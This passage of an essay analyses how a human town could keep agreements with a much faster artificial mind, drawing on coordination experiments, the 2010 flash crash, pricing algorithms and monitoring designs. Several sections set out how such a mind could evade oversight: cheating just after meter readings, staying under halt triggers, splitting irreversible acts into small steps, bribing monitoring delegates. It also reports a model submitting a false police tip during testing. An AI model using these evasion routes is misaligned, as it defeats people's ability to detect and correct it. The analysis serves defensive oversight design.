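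A fixed share also has to last after humans have become a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They recognise that people would object to genetically engineering children to be loyal to their parents' institutions. They answer that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway, so they may as well choose ones with good results. But in the 2023 paper they also warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when a mind's makers have engineered that consent. If the town had designed the fast mind to be happy with one vote and a trickle of water, its agreement would be poor evidence that the terms were fair.

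## Building trust when one side must wait for the other

Terms can be fair without giving either side a reason to believe the other will keep them. People judge whether someone will keep an agreement partly by how quickly they agree to it. If someone asks a friend for a loan, an immediate yes sounds more willing than a yes after a long silence. That judgement only works if both people think at about the same speed, so the town and the fast mind could easily misread each other.

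### What people read into a pause

Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, measured how much observers can learn from the time someone takes to decide. Sixteen people chose between different ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. They took longest when the two options were about equally far from the split they liked best. Another 46 people then watched recordings of these decisions and estimated each person's preferred split. When the observers could see the options and the time taken, but not the choice, their estimates correlated with the true preferences at 0.41. When they saw the choices, the correlation was 0.84, and seeing the timing as well made no difference, so a pause is useful mainly when better evidence is unavailable.

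*Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* found that people cooperate faster than they defect in cooperative surroundings, and defect faster than they cooperate in uncooperative ones, so a quick answer isn't always a kind one. Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) point out in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* that quick decisions tend to influence other people more than slow ones, even though they may contain more errors. The fast mind could always answer first in a meeting with the townspeople, so it might have more influence than they do.

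If a councillor hesitates for three seconds, the fast mind waits 50 subjective minutes, though it could correct for the difference by dividing the councillor's pauses by a thousand. If the mind hesitates for three of its own seconds, the pause lasts only three milliseconds for the councillor, who can't detect it among the much longer delays of an ordinary long-distance line and so has nothing to correct.

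People still read meaning into AI systems' delays. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users took a chatbot's thinking time as a sign of effort. They felt that a chatbot giving emotional support was pausing to consider their needs, and imagined that one giving expert advice was working on a better suggestion. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used the same model at every delay and found that the delay changed how thoughtful the answers seemed, although trust stayed high even after a 20-second wait. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays did reduce trust, perhaps because silence is more awkward in a conversation than when someone is waiting for finished work.

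These impressions are easy to manipulate. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) quotes a description of latency as "a tunable design variable". A fast mind that wanted to seem reluctant to raise the price of water could wait two seconds before announcing the increase.

### A card game in which time is the only signal

In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Xiulin Yang, Sirisha Gudavalli and Jennifer Hu tested whether people and AI systems can coordinate by timing alone, using a two-player version of the card game *The Mind*. The cards are numbered from 1 to 100, and each player gets one in the first level, two in the second, and so on up to ten. The players must play all their cards in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. They know only their own hand, the cards already played, how many cards their partner still holds and how long ago the last card was played.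 Playing a card while the partner holds a lower one counts as an error.

The researchers wrote five kinds of scripted partner. A *linear* partner waits half a second for every step between the last card played and its own lowest card. A *Bayesian* partner also takes into account that the longer the other player waits, the less likely they are to hold a low card. It plays once it is 85% sure that its own card is lower. If each player has one card and the partner's is a 40, the linear partner plays it after 20 seconds and the Bayesian one after about 13. The linear and Bayesian partners each came in two versions, one with a fixed tempo and one that adjusted its tempo after every card. The fifth partner decided at random each second whether to play.

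The 150 human participants, 30 for each kind of partner, could earn a bonus for finishing quickly with few errors. Three computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a screen as a person would, played through the same interface. Ten text models played in simulated time. At each step, the model received a prompt stating how long it had waited, then chose whether to play or keep waiting.

The computer-use agents could match people's success rates but took much longer to finish. Some text models were faster and more accurate than the most efficient people, though simulated seconds aren't really comparable with a person's. People and AI systems generally did best with Bayesian partners. A Bayesian strategy also best explained the timing of people with Bayesian partners and of most of the larger models, while the smaller models looked closer to random. People varied their approach more, and with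 the random and fixed linear partners they mostly seemed to wait about the same time whatever the cards.

People also got better as they played. The table gives the share of cards that people and GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, played too early with the partners that adjusted their tempo.

| Player | Scripted partner | First third of the game | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
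| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The partners' own error rates hardly changed, so the improvement came from the people. The researchers conclude that people adapted to their partners and the models did not. The last row supports this only weakly, because GPT-6 Astra's errors fell by about the same proportion as people's. It played only ten games with each partner, so the drop could be chance, and it started with fewer errors. The wider pattern is better evidence, because people's success rates rose with all five kinds of partner, while most models either became more accurate by slowing down or sped up and made more mistakes.

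All the partners except the random one started at the same tempo, which the researchers had chosen after a pilot study, so the experiment can't show how players would cope with a large difference in speed, though the rules of the game give some idea. Suppose the fast mind used the linear strategy and waited half a *subjective* second per step. It would play even the 100 within a twentieth of a second, before a person could press a button. To learn the person's tempo, it would have to wait long enough to see them play. If it then adjusted as the scripted partners did, giving each new observation a weight of 30%, it would come within 5% of the person's tempo after nine of their cards. Because the person could never reach the mind's tempo, the shared pace would have to be close to the human one, and a 20-second wait would last more than five subjective hours for the mind.

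A partner willing to wait might still misjudge how long it has waited. When the researchers asked text models for a decision every half or quarter of a second instead of every second, many of the models changed how long they waited. The models seemed to respond partly to the number of times they had been asked. An agent that measured its wait this way would wait less time the faster its operator ran it, even if its instructions stayed the same.

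People can sometimes teach a partner to slow down. One participant reported pausing between cards to get the partner to do the same. This would work with a fast mind only if it were still watching for the person's cards.

### Why fast minds might keep to themselves

Sandberg argues that the slowest participant in any exchange sets the overall speed. Fast systems therefore have a reason to deal mostly with other fast systems and to limit their contact with people. Milder versions of this already exist. Organisations sideline colleagues who are slow to reply, and engineers design software to make as few requests as possible to slow components.

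Waiting wastes a fast mind's time only if it has nothing else to do. Suppose it runs about a thousand times faster than people. If people take 30 seconds to reply and the mind needs 30 of its own seconds to answer, it can keep about a thousand conversations going and rarely be idle. It could also leave the talking to a copy running at human speed, which would be much cheaper to run. So a fast mind that sold water to a thousand households would have little reason to avoid dealing with them.

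The fast mind would have more reason to avoid people if each step of its work depended on their last answer. Suppose a job takes it one subjective year, or just under nine hours by the clock. One question that takes the town an hour to answer makes the job 11% longer. Ten such questions, asked one after another, more than double it. The mind could save most of that time by asking all ten at once, which would do the town no harm. It could also guess the answers or get them from another fast mind, but then the town would have no say.

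A fast mind would still talk to slow ones when they had something it couldn't get elsewhere, such as a legal right to the water, control of the valve or knowledge of what they wanted. It might also talk to them because it liked them. The town could keep some decisions for itself so that the mind had to ask. But the more each wait set the mind back, the more it would gain by making the town's consent unnecessary.

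Hanson expects speed to become a mark of class among emulated minds, or ems. Fast ems would tend to be the bosses, own more, host the meetings and hear the news first. Slow ems would seem closer to death, since an em running at a millionth of human speed would experience only about a minute of a two-year era. A few slow ems might still be trusted with long-term investments because of their reputation for taking a wider view. A slow em could move to faster hardware for an important meeting, but humans couldn't, so they would be stuck in the slow class.

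This is a forecast based on what gives people status now, and speed alone doesn't seem to be enough. Trading programs react far faster than human traders, but nobody treats them as social superiors. Their owners take the profits and can switch them off. Hanson's fast ems have high status largely because they also own things and give orders. The town's position would depend heavily on who owned the reservoir.

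Even without a class system, separation would make norms harder to share. Fast minds that dealt mainly with each other could settle what counted as a fair price or a polite refusal before people in the town knew it was being discussed.

### Whether people extend their norms to machines

Trust also depends on how people treat the artificial mind. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review evidence that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial and feel less guilty about exploiting it, a pattern called the "machine penalty". In one experiment they describe, bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when the partners learned they were playing with a bot. Overall, the review finds that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

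*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 people in which the penalty did not appear. Each group had three people and a bot labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who contributed it.

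Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round. The label made an average difference of 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5.

But the players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. Some bots always gave everything and others never gave anything, with no significant difference in what people contributed. The result suggests that people will keep up a norm in a group that includes a machine. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a machine whose behaviour they could see, as the town could if the fast mind's meter readings were public.

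In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) made the partner's behaviour fully visible. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Without any conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it only to 85%. People who chatted before every round cooperated at least as much with the AI as others did with a human.

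But they trusted the AI differently. Their most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move, while with the AI it was to cooperate whatever happened. This was safe with GPT-5.2, which nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it would be risky with a patient mind waiting for a better moment to cheat. Participants also kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. A fast mind that knew this might discount the town's warnings.

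The success of a single chat is encouraging for partners who can't easily keep talking. Anwar and Georgalos think one chat was enough because the AI was so predictable that later conversations had little to repair. A fast mind would have 2.7 years to change its views between daily meetings, so the town couldn't count on it to be as predictable.

Norms that people never put into words may be harder to share. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where one person controlled a pedestrian and another a car, and both wanted to cross first without colliding. Five language models coordinated poorly when they replaced one of the players. Telling them to work out the other side's intentions didn't fix this, and telling them to avoid risk made them too timid.

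The researchers then compared good encounters with bad ones and drew three principles from them. Players should make the outcome predictable early, yield when the other claims priority, and recognise who has the advantage. Adding these principles to the instructions made all five models better at coordinating with people. A fast mind joining the town might likewise need someone to explain the customs that residents follow without thinking.

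Neither side thought much faster than the other in any of these experiments. In two of them, the AI was the slower partner. In the games with a chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos allowed 120 seconds for each chat with GPT-5.2 and 40 seconds for each chat with another person, because the model took time to reply. Yang and colleagues' language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers tested them on recorded encounters. The experiments support the idea that people can extend norms to machines, but whether those norms would hold if one side were a thousand times faster remains untested.

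### Arrangements for dealing across the gap

The town and the fast mind could still avoid some obvious misunderstandings by exchanging messages at a fixed time, such as noon every day. Neither side would then need to interpret silence at any other hour, and both would know that a missed noon message was significant. The mind could collect its questions and send them together. The schedule would need an exception for emergencies, and someone would have to decide what counted as one, since a minor leak could seem urgent to a mind that had years to worry about it before the next message.

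Acknowledgements would help between those times. If the council takes a week to reply to a proposal, the mind waits 19 subjective years without knowing whether anyone received it. An automatic receipt could arrive within a second and give the date when the council will decide. It should also state that nobody has read or accepted the proposal yet. Otherwise the mind could send ten thousand proposals overnight and treat the receipts as consent.

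Both sides should state their commitments in calendar time. A promise to act "soon" or "after careful thought" could differ in meaning by a factor of a thousand, and the text models that counted prompts instead of seconds show how a machine could get this wrong without intending to cheat. Giving a date and an hour leaves less room for error but doesn't make the promise easier to keep. If the faster mind agrees on Monday to close a valve on Friday, the agreement will be 11 years old by its own count when the time comes to honour it. The mind and any copies it made in the meantime would need a written record.

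Each side could also appoint a delegate that runs at the other's speed. The mind could send a human-speed copy of itself to council meetings, where its pauses would mean roughly what a person's do. The town could have a fast AI system speak for it among the fast minds and perhaps help enforce the rules there. Yang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they trained small, quick programs on the principles they had found. In live play with people, these programs scored 43% more than pairs of humans did.

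Delegates would soon lose touch with those they represent. After a month, the fast mind would be 82 years older than the copy it had sent to the council, and the two might no longer agree. The town's fast delegate would have spent those 82 years among fast minds with almost no word from home. Replacing both delegates every day would limit the drift to under three years, but neither would have long to get to know the other side.

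## Detecting and stopping breaches in time

Fixed schedules and clear dates prevent misunderstandings, but they don't stop a partner that means to cheat. Someone has to notice the breach and respond while a response can still help. Sandberg points out that responding too late can make things worse. A person who reacts late when steering a boat turns the rudder too far, then overcorrects, and the boat swings from side to side.

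The standard mathematics of delayed feedback gives a limit on how old information can be before corrections based on it make things worse. Suppose the town controls the reservoir's level with a valve, and each day it tries to close a tenth of the gap between the level it wants and the latest level it knows. If its information is less than about 4 days old, the level settles smoothly. Between 4 and 16 days, the level overshoots a few times before settling. Beyond 16 days, each swing is larger than the last, and the town would do better to leave the valve alone. Correcting half as hard would let the town use information twice as old, but it would fix problems more slowly. A controller has the same difficulty if it keeps its old pace when the reservoir starts to change faster.

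Sandberg distinguishes this from a second kind of failure, in which every part of a system works as intended but the whole does not. Both kinds have occurred in financial markets, the best-documented case of people and much faster machines operating under the same rules.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then began to recover. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, reported their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). Then one firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track an index of large US companies and were worth over $4 billion in total.

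The firm left the job to a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were soon passing the same contracts back and forth. In one stretch of about 15 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports. The selling program counted this circular trade as volume, so those 15 seconds alone required it to sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, when there were hardly any new buyers.

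The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to rebound at that pause, according to slides from the SEC (2010). Many people were also working with old information. For more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more (ForexLive, 2010), and 20 seconds would be five and a half hours for the fast mind.

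Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit. It took years to establish that there was some cheating. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that helped push prices down that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. People still disagree about how much those orders contributed.

### Crashes too short to watch

People could watch the flash crash as it happened. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for price movements too short to watch. They counted a crash whenever a share's price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern in reverse. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, a dozen or more per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were ten times as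 common as those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act on it. The sizes of the price events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, as slower price movements do. When the researchers included shorter events, the fit broke down close to these human response times, at 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They infer that machines set prices without any human influence below those durations.

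Their explanation is that programs crowd into the same strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds can use only a little of the recent past, so it has few strategies to choose from. In the researchers' model, traders who look at the last *m* price movements have 2^(*m*+1) strategies available. With three movements there are 16, so if a hundred programs are trading, about six share each strategy and tend to buy or sell together. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings about twice as large when strategies are plentiful, but four times as large when traders are crowded.

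Johnson and colleagues didn't know who had made each trade, so their evidence for crowding is indirect. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that the dominant factor is liquidity, meaning how much traders stand ready to buy or sell. When few offers are open, even an ordinary order can move the price a long way. Both explanations could be right. Either way, the journal version of the earlier work, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, concludes that speeding the market up produced new behaviour, not just a faster version of the old. Rules written for the slower market may not cover this new behaviour.

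One of the crashes that Johnson and colleagues illustrate lasted 25 milliseconds. The fast mind would experience that as 25 seconds, long enough to see what was happening and make money from it.

### Races worth two pounds each

When a share trades on several exchanges and its price jumps on one of them, the offers on the others are briefly out of date. The first trader to reach them profits at the expense of whoever posted them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often this happens. Ordinary market records leave out orders that failed, so they show the winners of these races but not the losers. The researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, a sample of 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

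Traders raced for the average large company's shares 537 times a day, or about once a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The races cost everyone else about £5 on a £100,000 trade. If other exchanges resemble London's in 2015, the cost across share markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year.

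The fast mind would lose these races if it relied on its own reactions. With human reflexes sped up a thousandfold, it would experience ten millionths of a second as a hundredth of a second, which is much too short to react. It would have to use specialised machines, as human traders do, so even an honest fast mind might own tools that could break a rule before it noticed.

### Sellers who reprice at different speeds

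Unequal speed can also cost people money when nobody has broken a rule. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large US online retailers over about eighteen months. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more price changes than usual over the next three days.

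Brown and MacKay argue that a slow seller has little reason to cut its prices if it knows a fast rival will immediately undercut it. Suppose the town and the fast mind sell bottled water, which costs them nothing to produce. Each sells 10 − 2*p* + *q* bottles, where *p* is its own price and *q* is the other's. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 3.33 and earns 22.2. Now suppose the town sets its price once a week and the mind can respond at once. The town does best by charging 3.57, because it knows the mind will then raise its own price too, though only to 3.39. The town then earns 22.3 and the mind 23.0. Both earn more than before, with the mind gaining more than the town, and buyers pay higher prices.

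In Brown and MacKay's model of the five retailers, unequal speeds raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market where all retailers set prices simultaneously. These estimates depend on the model, and the slow retailers may have had other reasons to charge more. But the mechanism makes norms harder to enforce, because an investigator looking for a secret agreement would find none. MacKay and Brown told the UK's competition authority that a fast algorithm can look competitive because its owner charges the lowest prices, yet still raise prices for everyone.

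Automatic responses can also amplify each other. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon booksellers selling the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, that would take 52 rounds. At one round a day, someone would have almost two months to notice the mistake, and at one round a second, less than a minute.

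### What a 13-day limit demands

When there is an agreement to break, the town has just under 13 days to respond to a fast mind with 2% inborn impatience, given the payoffs used earlier. Everything from detecting the breach to stopping it has to fit into that time. Suppose the town needs two days to check that its meter is working, three days for the council to decide, and half a day to close the valve. The mind can choose when to cheat, so it will start just after a meter reading.

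| How the town reads the meter and responds | Longest lag | What cheating is worth to the mind per year (keeping the agreement is worth 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, with a valve that closes by itself | 1 hour | 1.01 |
| Continuously, then check, decide and close | 5.5 days | 2.04 |
| Weekly, then check, decide and close | 12.5 days | 2.98 |
| Monthly, then check, decide and close | 35.5 days | 4.43 |

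The weekly routine works by a few hours. One councillor's illness could be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Unannounced readings would help a little, because the mind couldn't time its cheating to start just after one. If a reading was equally likely at any moment, one every eight and a half days on average would be enough, instead of one every seven days on a fixed schedule. The type of meter matters more. A meter that shows only the current flow would miss an hour of theft between readings, but one that records the total, like a household water meter, would still show it a week later.

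Organisations can take much longer than 13 days to respond to a breach, even when the AI system runs at ordinary speed. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a police website and claimed to have information about a murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October, after 81 days. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. The fast mind would have lived through 222 years in those 81 days. With a lag that long, cheating at the reservoir would be worth 4.95 a year to it, almost as much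 as if nobody ever responded.

The tip was not a breach as defined here, because the model gained nothing by it and its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic read the transcript as showing the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The model's speed didn't cause the delay either. The police website's spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators, but nobody learned from this that an AI system was sending false tips. An automatic defence can limit the damage from a breach without shortening the response lag.

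Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic then ended the test process and added a validation step for future ones. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the US government also said it now required AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. A duty to notify can shorten only the last nine of the 81 days, so someone would also have to read the records sooner to shorten the first 72.

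### Trading halts

A halt pauses all activity when a measurement crosses a limit. It could work during the flash crash because it needs no human decision at that moment and no proof that anyone has cheated. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day, but warned that it might be too short after major news.

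Five seconds is a long time for trading programs and feels like about 83 minutes to the fast mind, but it is barely enough for a person to read a headline. A halt long enough for the town to think would have to last days. At the reservoir, that could mean days without water, so the town would want a trigger that rarely went off by mistake.

A good trigger would go off whenever there was danger, and only then. Sandberg doubts this is achievable in general, because a halt stops only the events its designers described in advance and can create a false sense of security about the rest. If the valve shut whenever the mind drew more than a set amount in an hour, the mind could draw slightly less every hour for a year. It could also rush to take what it wanted just before it expected a halt.

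### Batch auctions

Aquilina and colleagues trace the races on stock exchanges to a design flaw that the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim identified in 2015. Exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so even when many traders see the same news at the same instant and react equally well, one comes first and takes the profit. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, treats them as simultaneous, and fills them at the single price that balances supply and demand.

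Suppose the town is offering 100 units of water at $10 each when news of a drought raises their value to $12. On an ordinary exchange, the first trader to react buys all of them at $10 and makes $200 at the town's expense. In a batch auction, a second trader also has time to bid. If one offers $11, the other can still profit by offering $11.50, so the bidding rises to about $12. The town gets about $12 a unit even though it didn't change its offer.

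This protection requires a second bidder. If the fast mind were the only one to hear the news before the auction closed, it could bid $10 and keep the $200. The interval between auctions therefore has to be much longer than slower buyers need to respond. Among trading firms whose reaction times differ by 10 millionths of a second, an auction every second would give the faster one an advantage for only a hundred-thousandth of the time. If the other buyers in the town needed a day to respond, a weekly auction would still give the fast mind an advantage for a seventh of the time.

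Aquilina and colleagues calculate that getting rid of the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They estimated this from the 2015 data and a model, since the London exchange hadn't tried it. Batch auctions also remove only the advantage of reacting first, so the fast mind would still have far more time than anyone else to think about its bid. The auctions apply only to things people buy and sell, so they can't help enforce a ban on poisoning the water.

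### Deliberate delays

Some financial exchanges have proposed a "speed bump", a brief delay before orders take effect. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals from 2015 to 2019. If every order waits equally long, the fastest trader still arrives first, so a delay that protects slow traders has to treat orders differently. For example, it can hold up purchases but let sellers withdraw their offers at once. If the mind's purchases of water took effect after a week, the town would have that time to notice the drought and cancel.

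The slow side could abuse that right. The town could post attractive offers, wait to see who accepted, and cancel whenever the price moved in its favour. Buyers would soon stop taking its offers seriously.

The thirty days' notice in the reservoir agreement is also a deliberate delay. It is simple, it doesn't require the town to understand the mind's reasons, and it prevents harm, whereas other remedies only punish it after the fact. But although a delay gives people time to object, it doesn't help them spot what they should object to. It may also push business elsewhere. If the neighbouring town sold water without a delay, a fast mind would have a strong reason to buy there.

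### Bonds posted in advance

A bond is a deposit that the mind loses if it breaks the agreement. It can make up for a slow response, because the penalty is larger than the loss of future cooperation alone. Suppose the bond earns enough interest to compensate the mind for waiting. With the payoffs used earlier, it then has to be at least

(2e^(*rL*) − 4)/*r*,

which is zero at the 13-day limit and rises steeply after that. For the fast mind with 2% inborn impatience, the town's monthly routine, with its lag of 35.5 days, would call for a bond of about 0.5, or two months of the mind's income from the agreement. A lag of 81 days would call for about 8, which is nearly three years' income.

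The mind would probably refuse to post either. It discounts so steeply that a gain of 2 a year forever from cooperating is worth only 0.1 to it today. It would not lock up 0.5 to get that unless someone paid it 2,000% annual interest or its owner put up the money.

Bonds suit patient minds that face a large temptation. One example is the fast mind that discounts at 2% per calendar year but could gain 2,000 a year by cheating in electronic trading. It could steal about 194 in 35.5 days and would then lose future cooperation worth about 100, so a bond of about 95 would remove the temptation. Interest of 2% would be enough to make it willing to post the bond.

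Someone also has to hold the money and judge whether a breach took place. If the town did both, it could invent a breach and keep the bond, so the mind would want a neutral holder. No bond deters the mind from trying to seize power if success would also give it control of the bondholder.

### Human consent for irreversible acts

The town can let the mind act freely at its own speed in most matters but require human consent for irreversible acts, such as draining the reservoir, selling permanent water rights or publishing a secret. Sandberg argues for being slow here because people will usually know more later, and an irreversible act takes away the chance to use that knowledge.

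Consent protects people only if the process waits for it. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a phone call, but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Sandberg also describes drone pilots, who are the slowest part of a fast system and are blamed both for delaying it and for any wrong decision. People in that position will be tempted to approve whatever comes up. If the mind makes 10,000 decisions a day, the council may be able to properly consider only 20, or one in 500, so the agreement should treat the council's silence as refusal.

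Someone must also decide which acts are irreversible, and the mind could divide an irreversible act into small steps that each look harmless. Selling one more year's water is reversible in the sense that the town can decline to sell the next year's, but a thousand such sales could leave it with no water for a millennium.

But if the dam is about to burst, waiting an hour to find councillors could kill people. For fast-moving crises, Bostrom proposes preparing responses in advance so that people can start them quickly, an idea Sandberg takes up. The town might authorise the mind to open the spillway up to a stated amount during a flood, and have it report afterwards.

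Requiring consent in advance is the most useful remedy against the long-range planner, because halts and speed bumps do nothing about harm that takes centuries to appear. In theory, the planner would fear even a punishment centuries away, but someone would have to prove who had broken the rule. Consent is sought before the act, while the engineers who can question it are still alive, although political oversight of such long plans has its own difficulties.

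### A fast delegate for the slow side

Sandberg observes that an empire loses a province if the province can arm itself before troops arrive from the capital, so empires gave local governors the power to act at once. The town could likewise appoint a fast AI system to watch the reservoir and respond to breaches within milliseconds. With so little delay, even a very impatient mind would gain nothing by cheating.

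Just as the emperor had to worry about the governor, the town has to worry about its delegate. Suppose the delegate also runs a thousand times faster than people and discounts the future at 2% per subjective year. Undetected cheating would bring the mind an extra 2 a year, so it could offer the delegate up to that much to ignore the cheating. If the town checked on the delegate once a month and dismissed it for taking bribes, it would have to pay it more than 8 a year to keep it honest, but the whole agreement is worth only 2 a year to the town. With weekly checks, a little under 1 a year would be enough. An equally fast delegate that discounted at 2% per calendar year would need less than 0.01 a year even with monthly checks. The town should therefore care more about its delegate's patience than its speed, although patience is harder to measure.

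A loyal delegate can still do harm if its instructions are poor. The selling program in the flash crash was a fast delegate that did exactly what its owner had told it. Fast delegates may also have no time to check what they react to. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. Sandberg notes that traders who compete on speed can't stop to double-check, and that once others have reacted to a false signal, acting only on the truth may be irrational.

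Appointing two delegates to watch each other would make bribery harder, but they might learn to cooperate in ways that harm the town. The town could instead limit what a single delegate can do. If the delegate is a simple device that can close the mind's valve but can't open it or negotiate, the mind has little reason to bribe it except to keep it from acting. If the device fails, the mind goes without water until someone resets the device by hand. But such a device will catch only what it measures. To catch a fast mind that is quietly weakening the dam, the town would need a delegate clever enough to understand dams, and a way to trust that delegate between checks.

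## Keeping shared rules current without losing their purpose

The meaning of a rule changes as people and minds apply it, so a town could enforce its agreement perfectly and still enforce the wrong thing. Suppose the reservoir agreement forbids either side to "waste" water. In the first year, the town council has to decide two or three times what counts as waste. The fast mind lives through a thousand years in that time, and may decide the question thousands of times in its dealings with other fast minds. By the end of the year, the signing is as distant to it as King Cnut's laws are to people today. It could then, in complete sincerity, use "waste" to mean something that nobody in the town would recognise.

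How far the two meanings move apart depends on whether the changes keep going in the same direction. If every subjective year moved a mind's understanding one small step in the same direction, the fast mind would move a thousand times as far as a person in a calendar year. If the steps went in random directions, many would cancel out, and the fast mind would typically move only about 32 times as far, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. With the long-range planner, most of the change is in people's understanding. A planner running at human speed might remember exactly what the signatories meant, while forty generations of townspeople reinterpret it.

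Artificial minds may not know why they have changed. Westover and Khandelwal helped write a scenario in which an AI agent has a long-term memory so that it can spend months learning about new research topics. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to something such as democracy has changed, and isn't sure why.

Sandberg suggests that minds and organisations have a limited "change budget". They can absorb a certain amount of change and remain recognisably the same, but too much of the wrong kind destroys what made them valuable. A faster mind reaches this limit sooner. If 0.1% of a mind's opinions changed permanently in each subjective year, a person would still hold more than 90% of their opinions at the end of their life, but the fast mind would hold only 37% of its own after one calendar year. Sandberg adds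 that people often accept a gradual transformation that they would reject if it happened overnight. A change that the fast mind made gradually over 500 of its own years would take only six months for the town.

### How groups of AI agents form and change conventions

Experiments with language models give some idea of how norms develop without people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Two copies at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five games, and its instructions never mentioned a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the group settled on a single letter, in three cases within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

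When the only choices were Q and M, single agents showed no measurable preference, but groups tended to settle on one letter more often than the other. This happened because of how agents responded to a mixed record. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%.

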